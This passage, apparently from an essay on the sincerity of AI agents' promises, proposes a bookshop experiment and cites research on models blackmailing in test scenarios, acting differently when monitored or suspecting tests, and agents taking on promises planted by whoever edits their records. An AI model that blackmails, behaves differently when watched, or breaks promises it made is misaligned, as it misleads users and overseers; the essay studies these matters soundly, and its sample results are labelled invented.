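Birch supports the doubt with an example. Patients in Britain used to see the same doctor each time, and now they often see a different one who has read the notes. If your doctor told you that detailed transcripts would make the next doctor the same person, you would object that this isn't psychological continuity. Keeling and Street reply that the next doctor has a different mind, whereas two running copies of one model have identical dispositions. If the next doctor had the first one's memories and character as well as the notes, it would be much less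 strange to say you were continuing the same conversation.

Keeling and Street's reply covers an agent that resumes with the same weights and the full conversation, but it doesn't fully cover one that resumes with a single line in a ledger. A person with a diary often has little more. Someone who promises on Monday to phone her aunt on Friday may write "aunt, 6 pm" and not think about it again until she sees the page. We still consider the promise hers and sincere, even though she needed the diary to keep it. Writing the entry was part of meaning to phone. Derek Parfit counted carrying out an earlier intention among the links that connect a person's mind over time, and here the diary helps make that link.

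The comparison works best when the agent writes the entry itself in order to keep its promise, and would correct the entry if the appointment moved. It works less well when software scans every reply for the words "I'll remind you" and schedules a message. Such a system might be extremely reliable, but the model's only contribution to keeping the promise is writing the words that trigger the software.

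People can recognize their own handwriting in a diary, but agents may have no similar way to check their records. If you found "lend Tom $500" in your diary in a stranger's handwriting, you would probably wonder who had written it. Wei and colleagues gave their models only a transcript in which the assistant had already made a promise. When nobody tried to cancel it, the smaller Qwen model and Gemma carried it out in 92% of runs. They treated a promise someone else had written for them as their own. This helps a model take over promises from an earlier session, but it also lets anyone who can edit the record give the agent new promises or cancel old ones.

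*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may be able to state each of its goals and constraints when asked without having them all in its context when it acts. A diary entry that the agent can recite on request may therefore fail to guide it at 9 am. For the ledger to function as a lasting intention, the entry must be in the agent's context when it chooses what to do, and must affect the choice.

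The ledger's role is clearest when the model is replaced. Suppose an agent promises the dentist reminder on Thursday evening and records the promise, and the company installs a new model at midnight. On Friday the new model reads the entry and sends the reminder. The new model didn't make the promise, and nothing it does can change whether Thursday's promise was sincere. Yet the user has no complaint, just as a patient has none when a new doctor phones with test results that the old one promised. The practice owed the patient that call and kept its promise through the doctor on duty.

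## Where the criteria disagree and how to test them

An agent's promise might be sincere because the agent intended the act when it promised, because the promise made it readier to act, or because the promise went on guiding it after its context changed. When a reliable agent promises something easy, all three usually hold, so easy cases can't show which one matters. Six harder cases can:

| Case | Intention when promising | Conduct | Persistence |
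|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder with no scheduler | Sincere only if the agent meant to send it and believed it could | Insincere, unless the agent sets reminders when it has a scheduler | Insincere, since nothing remains to act on |
| A refund promised, then withheld | Unknown, probably insincere | Insincere | Insincere |
| Planned to lie, but kept its word | Insincere | Sincere, if the announcement helped change its mind | Sincere, since the announcement held |
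| Meant its announcement, then changed its mind | Sincere | Insincere, unless it had a good reason | Insincere |
| Promise lost in a summary | Sincere, if the agent intended the act | Sincere, if the agent keeps promises it can still read | Insincere |
| Kept, but the agent would have done the act anyway | Sincere, if the agent intended the act | Insincere, unless the promise would matter once the other reason was gone | Unclear, since the act happens whether or not the promise survives |

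The public commitment view gives the same answer in every row: if the words were a promise, somebody owed the act.

### Which verdicts are hard to accept

The persistence criterion gives its strangest result when a summary omits a promise. If an engineer shortens the summaries on Thursday to save money, and a promise from Tuesday drops out, the criterion implies that the engineer has made Tuesday's promise insincere. It is also too strict for an agent that promised a reminder because a broken tool had reported success.

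The conduct criterion gives the wrong result when an agent plans to break a promise as it makes it, but making the promise helps change its mind and it keeps its word. Under the criterion, that promise counts as sincere. The criterion also works poorly for promises to do what the promisor would have done anyway, such as the neighbor's promise to be on her usual bus.

None of the six verdicts based on intention is hard to accept, but four depend on facts that a transcript doesn't contain. The other two are definite only because experimenters asked the agents for their private plans, and those plans may not show what led the agents to say what they did.

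I think intention defines sincerity, because it is the only criterion that distinguishes lying from forgetting or changing one's mind. Conduct is evidence of intention, because an agent that intends to do something will usually turn down offers that conflict with it.

Persistence mostly measures whether the deployment is trustworthy. It combines two things worth separating: whether the agent keeps its promise despite a better offer, which is evidence of intention, and whether the promise survives when the agent's context is summarized, which depends largely on the software. But if the agent knew the text would disappear and didn't save a note, losing the promise is also evidence about its intention.

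A user deciding whether to set an alarm should care more about persistence and ability than about sincerity. Tang and colleagues point out that when an agent promises something it can't do, the gap between word and deed is already fixed when it makes the promise. The withheld refund is different because the gap opened later and the agent could have closed it.

### A bookshop with one atlas

Each existing experiment lacks something needed to separate the criteria. Shi and colleagues recorded plans, announcements and actions, but every agent made an announcement, so we don't know what the agents would have done without one. The experiment with Alice's meeting room varied who tried to cancel the promise, but the researchers had written the promise themselves.

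Suppose an agent runs a second-hand bookshop for a simulated week, with instructions to run it well. On Tuesday a customer, Maya, asks it to hold the shop's only copy of an old atlas until Friday, when she will come and pay $40. On Thursday someone else offers $55. The agent keeps its promise to Maya if the atlas is still there on Friday. It doesn't need a timer to do this, so a missing tool can't explain a failure.

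The experiment needs some agents that promise and some that don't. People who choose to promise may be more willing to do the act anyway, a problem that Li calls self-selection in *Do you keep your promise because you want to keep it*.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem with software by stopping the agent just before it answers Maya and sampling many replies. Some will be promises ("I'll keep it for you until Friday") and others will be noncommittal ("Thanks, I've noted that you'd like the atlas"). All the copies have the same weights and context, so the ones that promise are no more scrupulous than the others. Refusals belong in neither group, because they may make a sale more likely.

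If each copy writes a private plan before it replies, self-selection becomes a problem again, because a plan to keep the atlas could cause both the promise and the later conduct. The researchers should therefore compare replies that make the promise with noncommittal replies that follow the same plan. They should delete the plan before Thursday so that the agent can't follow it as an instruction. They should also run other copies without a plan, in case asking for one changes what the agent does.

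Writing the promise for the agent would be easier, but it could distort the result. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning in scenarios where the models tended to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that five chat models each continued their own text with more confidence than text by other models. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models also notice that they didn't write an earlier turn, or drift away from it. Adding a group with an inserted promise would show how much inserting the promise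 changes the result.

On Thursday, the agent gets the $55 offer with the whole conversation in its context, with a summary of it, or in a new session with only a ledger. The agents that didn't promise go through the same steps, and their ledger says that Maya asked about the atlas and is coming on Friday. If it left her out, the promising agents' ledger might help simply because it mentions her.

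Before Thursday, the researchers ask separate copies of the agent what they would do if someone offered more for the atlas, because being asked could itself change what an agent does. The predictions should cover agents that promised and agents that didn't, because people's predictions are much less accurate for those who have promised. In experiments reported in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* (Woike and Kanngiesser, 2019), outsiders guessed that 30% of people who had made no promise would pay back some money, and 33% did. They guessed 58% for people who had promised, and 95% paid. An agent could similarly underestimate how often it keeps its own promises.

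### The promise effect

The promise effect is how much more often the agent does the act because it promised to:

promise effect = P(keeps the atlas | promised) − P(keeps the atlas | didn't promise).

The following results are invented, with 200 runs in each group:

| Context on Thursday | Promised | Didn't promise | Promise effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 70% | 40% | 30 points | about 21 to 39 |
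| Summary | 45% | 40% | 5 points | about −5 to 15 |

If p₁ and p₀ are the two rates and n is the number of runs in each group, the interval is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n].

With the whole conversation, the square root is about 0.047, which gives 30 points plus or minus 9.

With the summary, the interval includes zero, so the promise may have had a small effect or none. With 2,000 runs in each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 2 to 8 points. The fall from 30 points to 5 is clearer, since its 95% interval is about 12 to 38 points.

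A large promise effect doesn't make an agent reliable. An agent that keeps the atlas 97% of the time after promising and 96% of the time otherwise has a promise effect of only one point, but Maya would do better with it than with the agent in the table. The effect also can't be large if agents nearly always keep the atlas without promising, so the researchers should adjust the rival offer until the agents that didn't promise turn it down about half the time.

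### What each view would conclude

Someone who thinks sincerity is an intention would need more evidence than the 30 points, because the agent might not have decided anything until it reread its promise on Thursday. The private plans can help show when it decided. If the promise effect is just as large when the agent planned to sell to the highest bidder as when it planned to keep the atlas, the effect probably comes from reading the promise later. If the agent keeps its promise mainly when it had planned to, that supports sincerity in those runs. The result after summarization wouldn't change this person's judgment of Tuesday's promise.

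A conduct theorist would count the 30 points in the agent's favor, but would add that the agent broke 60 of its 200 promises for an extra $15, which is hardly a good reason. For the runs with a summary, the theorist would first check whether the summary still mentioned the promise. If it did, selling the atlas anyway counts against the agent, but otherwise the agent may only have forgotten.

The promise fails the persistence criterion because it had little or no effect after the summary. If the effect returned to 25 points in a new session with a ledger, the deployment with the ledger would pass. I think that would be a reason to install a ledger, but it wouldn't show what the agent meant on Tuesday.

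On the commitment view, Maya was owed the atlas in every run with a promise, whatever the promise effect was. The promisor failed her in 60 runs with the whole conversation and 110 with the summary. A skeptic could accept these numbers and still deny that the agent promised anything, on the grounds that setting an alarm clock also affects what happens in the morning but isn't a promise.

### Obeying, repeating and suspecting a test

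The agent might keep the atlas because Maya asked it to, and its own promise might add nothing. Woike and Kanngiesser's experiments show that a request alone can have a large effect. Online workers chose between receiving 5 cents and receiving 15 cents with 5 cents to pay back later. Among those who took the 15 cents, 94–95% paid back the 5 cents if they had promised to, 74% if the researchers had only asked them to, and 33% if paying back was merely an option. The difference between being asked and merely having the option was 41 points, which is most of the 61-point difference between promising and having the option.

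So Maya should make the same request in both groups, and the noncommittal replies should acknowledge it. Adding a group in which she says she is coming on Friday but doesn't ask for anything would show how much the request contributes.

The agent may also just be staying consistent with earlier text. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a "yes" or "no" into a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing. In 22 open models, the first answer shifted the second, although the conversation included no request for consistency. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that one token, so it must have caused the shift. In the same way, the words "I'll keep it" might make the agent more likely to keep the atlas without working as a promise.

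The best control is to release the agent from its promise. In some runs, Maya writes on Wednesday that she has found another copy and no longer needs the atlas. The agent's promise is still in its context, but it no longer owes her anything. If it keeps turning down the $55, it is probably just staying consistent with its earlier words. If it sells, it has at least understood when the promise ended.

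Armstrong's work suggests another control for open models: researchers could remove a single direction from a model's internal activity and see whether the promise effect survives. In Armstrong's work, removing that direction left at most 17% of the shift in every model. The test would be imperfect because Armstrong found the direction using one-word answers, and removing it also changed some models' answers to questions asked on their own.

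The agent may also suspect a test, since a last copy, a trusting customer and a sudden higher offer could look like one. If the suspicion makes the agent more honest to the same extent in both groups, the subtraction removes its effect. Some of the effect remains if a promise followed by a temptation looks more like a test than the temptation alone does.

Asking the agent afterwards whether it was being tested isn't enough because, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, its answer doesn't show what it recognized while it was acting. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) uses a better method. It scores the reasoning in each episode from 0 (no suspicion) to 2 (an explicit statement that this is a test) and records whether the suspicion informs what the model does. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model raised the possibility of a test in 25% of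 monitored episodes and 10% of unmonitored ones, so suspicion can differ between conditions.

The bookshop researchers should compare these scores between the agents that promised and those that didn't. The scores can't detect suspicion that the agent never writes down, so the researchers should also add obvious signs of a test to some runs and see whether the effect of promising changes. The change could be small. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which stated awareness of being tested had little effect on behavior, and others in which it made models act more safely.

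### The promise and what it leads people to expect

Even with these controls, the agent might be responding to Maya's expectations rather than to its promise. A promise normally raises expectations, so someone who dislikes disappointing people will keep more promises without caring about promises as such. Economists have tried to separate these two motives in people.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, paired students and let them chat. One of each pair then chose between keeping €14 and leaving the partner nothing, or keeping €10 and giving the partner a five-in-six chance of €12. Most had promised to be generous. Before the choice, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner, who didn't know about the switch, and let them read what someone else had promised this partner. Deciders who had promised were generous in 73% of cases with their original partner, but in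 only 54% with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. They thought both kinds of partner expected about the same generosity.

This suggests that people care about keeping their word as well as about other people's hopes. But switching partners also removes the decider's responsibility for those hopes. And Vanberg's students could promise to be generous to each other, so some of them may have been keeping a deal. The gap nearly disappears when messages go only one way.

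In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) kept the pairs together and varied what one player could expect from the other. After one player had sent a message, often a promise, both learned whether a random device gave that player a five-in-six or a one-in-six chance of being able to pay. Players who could pay gave more when their partner had reason to expect more. This was mainly true of players who had promised, so people seem to care most about expectations they raised themselves.

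Both ideas can be applied to the bookshop. After the agent promises to keep the atlas, Maya might write either that she has booked a train for Friday or that she doubts the atlas will still be there. If the agent keeps the atlas much more often when she has booked the train, it is responding partly to what she expects or stands to lose. In another group of trials, the agent promises nothing, but it learns that the owner of the café next door, who has no authority over the shop, has told Maya that the atlas will be kept for her. Maya then expects the atlas without a promise from the agent or the shop. If the agent keeps it as often as it does after its own promise, the promise has added nothing beyond the expectation. If it sells the atlas more often in this group, its own promise affects what it does, though the difference could still come from a sense of responsibility for what Maya expects.
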